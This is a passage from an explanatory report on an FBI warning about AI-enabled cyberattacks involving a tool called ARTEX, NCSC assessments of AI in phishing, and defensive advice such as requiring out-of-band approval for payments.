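On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organizations, including government and law enforcement agencies, since at least October. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies or the attackers. The FBI also did not say how many incidents there were. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

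ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 control panels for ARTEX, the tool at the center of the FBI's warning, that were visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the tool was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, so the removal did little to stop it from spreading. The count doesn't measure attacks, because some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

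The agencies report less about phishing itself. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to support existing methods, including researching victims and manipulating people, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. Both are expert judgments, not counts. They are consistent with the low cost of personalized emails in the field experiments, but they don't show how many such emails criminals send or how many get through.

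Automated break-ins could still affect mail filtering. An attacker who breaks into a company's systems may be able to copy its mail, and each stolen mailbox contains private information about everyone who wrote to its owner. If these thefts become easier, more forged invoices will come from criminals who have read the real ones. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI reported this happening on a large scale.

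Some of the FBI's advice would help against both kinds of attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organizations to contain intrusions automatically and to require a person's approval for payments. For a hijacked invoice thread, approval helps only if the approver checks the new account outside the thread, for example by telephone. A manager at the building firm who only reads the same emails as the bookkeeper will probably approve the payment.
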